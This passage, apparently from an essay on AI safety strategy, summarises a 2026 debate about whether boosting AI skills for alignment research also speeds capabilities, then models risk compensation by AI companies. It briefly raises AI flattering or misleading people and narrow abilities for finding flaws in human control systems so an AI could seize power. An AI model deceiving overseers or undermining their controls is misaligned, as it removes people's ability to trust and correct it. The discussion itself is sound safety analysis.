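A related dispute in 2026 was about deliberately improving the AI capabilities that alignment research needs. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny had suggested making AI better at messy conceptual problems so that it could take over safety research while still relatively weak. Wei Dai had suggested improving its grasp of strategy, which might help people arrange a pause in AI development.

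A forum post replied that the same weaknesses hold back safety research and AI research generally. Models reason badly about messy questions and are unreliable when nobody can check the answer. Fixing either problem would probably help companies build stronger AI, leaving less time for work that better AI can't speed up much, such as persuading governments to pause. The post's example was the discovery that models reason better when told to think step by step. This pointed towards today's reasoning models, though it looked at the time like a harmless way to draw out an existing ability.

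The post also argued that trust is a bigger obstacle than competence to handing safety research over to AI. People would have to trust the AI not to flatter or mislead them, and making it a better philosopher doesn't give them reason to.

Caspar Oesterheld, who has worked on a set of decision-theory questions for testing AI, appears to have written a reply accepting that some speed-up was likely. He argued, however, that companies already spend so much on general skills such as coding and AI research that outsiders can add very little. He compared philosophy to Ainu, a language with few living speakers. One speaker could make models much better at debating ethics in Ainu without making them any better at it in English.

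A neglected skill can be easy to improve even if the general skills underneath it aren't, as the Ainu example shows. So progress on safety-related skills can be easy while the easy gains in capabilities are gone, which the critic had thought inconsistent. In consequential terms, the two also have different replacement delays, meaning the time until someone else would have made the same improvement. If a general technique raises the pace of progress by 2% but a company would have found it a month later, the speed-up is about 14 hours. If nobody else would have worked on AI philosophy for the next three years, an improvement there arrives up to three years early.

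By the same reasoning, some narrow skills are more dangerous than general ones. Oesterheld worried more about abilities that would help an AI seize power but that companies have little reason to develop, such as finding flaws in the systems people use to control it. An outsider who trained a model to do this might give AI this ability years before anyone else would have. A screen based on general capability benchmarks could easily miss it.

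Oesterheld replied to the question of trust by saying that current models are already aligned well enough that ordinary improvements make them more helpful. He found Claude Opus 5.5 much more useful for alignment experiments than Opus 4.1. His experience is good evidence about experiments whose results people can check, but weaker evidence about philosophical conclusions that they can't.

The critic's argument is strongest for training techniques, since companies can apply a new one to any subject. Oesterheld largely agrees, and suggests collecting data instead, for example by giving philosophers microphones to record their discussions. He says capabilities researchers usually tell him such data is too far from their products to help. That evidence is second-hand, but collecting data instead of developing techniques gives a project a practical way to limit how much it speeds up capabilities.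 The critic had already conceded that narrow philosophical skill was less likely to help automate AI research, and offered to reconsider if someone could show a skill improving without any method that others could reuse.

### How companies respond to safer AI

So far we have treated the safety benefit as fixed, but a company may respond to safer AI by taking more risks with it. Economists call this risk compensation, and the best-known example is Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

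A simple model shows how strong the effect could be. Let C be the capabilities a company deploys and S the amount of safety work that others have done:

chance of avoiding catastrophe = e^(−C/S)

The company values a good outcome at C + k, where k is how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. It chooses C to maximise that value multiplied by the chance of getting it, which gives C = S − k (or zero, if S is smaller than k). With k = 1, the results are:

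| Safety work | Capabilities the company chooses | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Chance if it had kept capabilities at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 37% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |

Doubling the safety work from 2 to 4 would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 61% to 78% if the company changed nothing else. Instead, the company triples the capabilities it deploys, and the chance falls to 47%.

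The result is so extreme because the company always wants more capabilities. Aviation is a more encouraging example. Nobody would fly in planes that crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so early safety improvements led to more crashes by making flying worthwhile. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain by flying more recklessly. Whether AI is more like early or late aviation depends on how much companies still want extra capabilities, which at present seems to be a great deal.

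Safety work can also remove a warning sign. A cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies won't sell, so its maker has to fix it or give up. If the dangers grow gradually as robots become more capable, the fix makes later robots safer too. But if a far more capable robot would fail in a quite different way, the fix may only have helped the company get to that robot with a profitable product and a good safety record.

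Another argument is that safety research handicaps careful companies, because they voluntarily adopt new tests and safeguards that slow them down, while reckless companies don't. Suppose a careful company is two months ahead and a new safety test adds a month to each of its next three models. A rival that skips the test ends up a month ahead, and then attracts the investors and has the best AI to help with its research. The forum writer who made this argument wanted more money for policy work, so that governments would make every company run the tests, but thought the weakest step was the claim that caution slows companies down. Whether it does depends on the safety method, since RLHF made products easier to sell.

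That commercial benefit complicates the avoidance rule. Reckless companies have a reason to adopt a safety method that also improves their products, but they may ignore one that only reduces risk. If the training method would cut the risk by 0.1 points when every company uses it, but the companies that adopt it account for only half the risk, the cut is 0.05 points and the break-even value falls from 5.2 to 2.6 points a year. A law requiring the method could restore the full benefit without making AI more attractive to investors.
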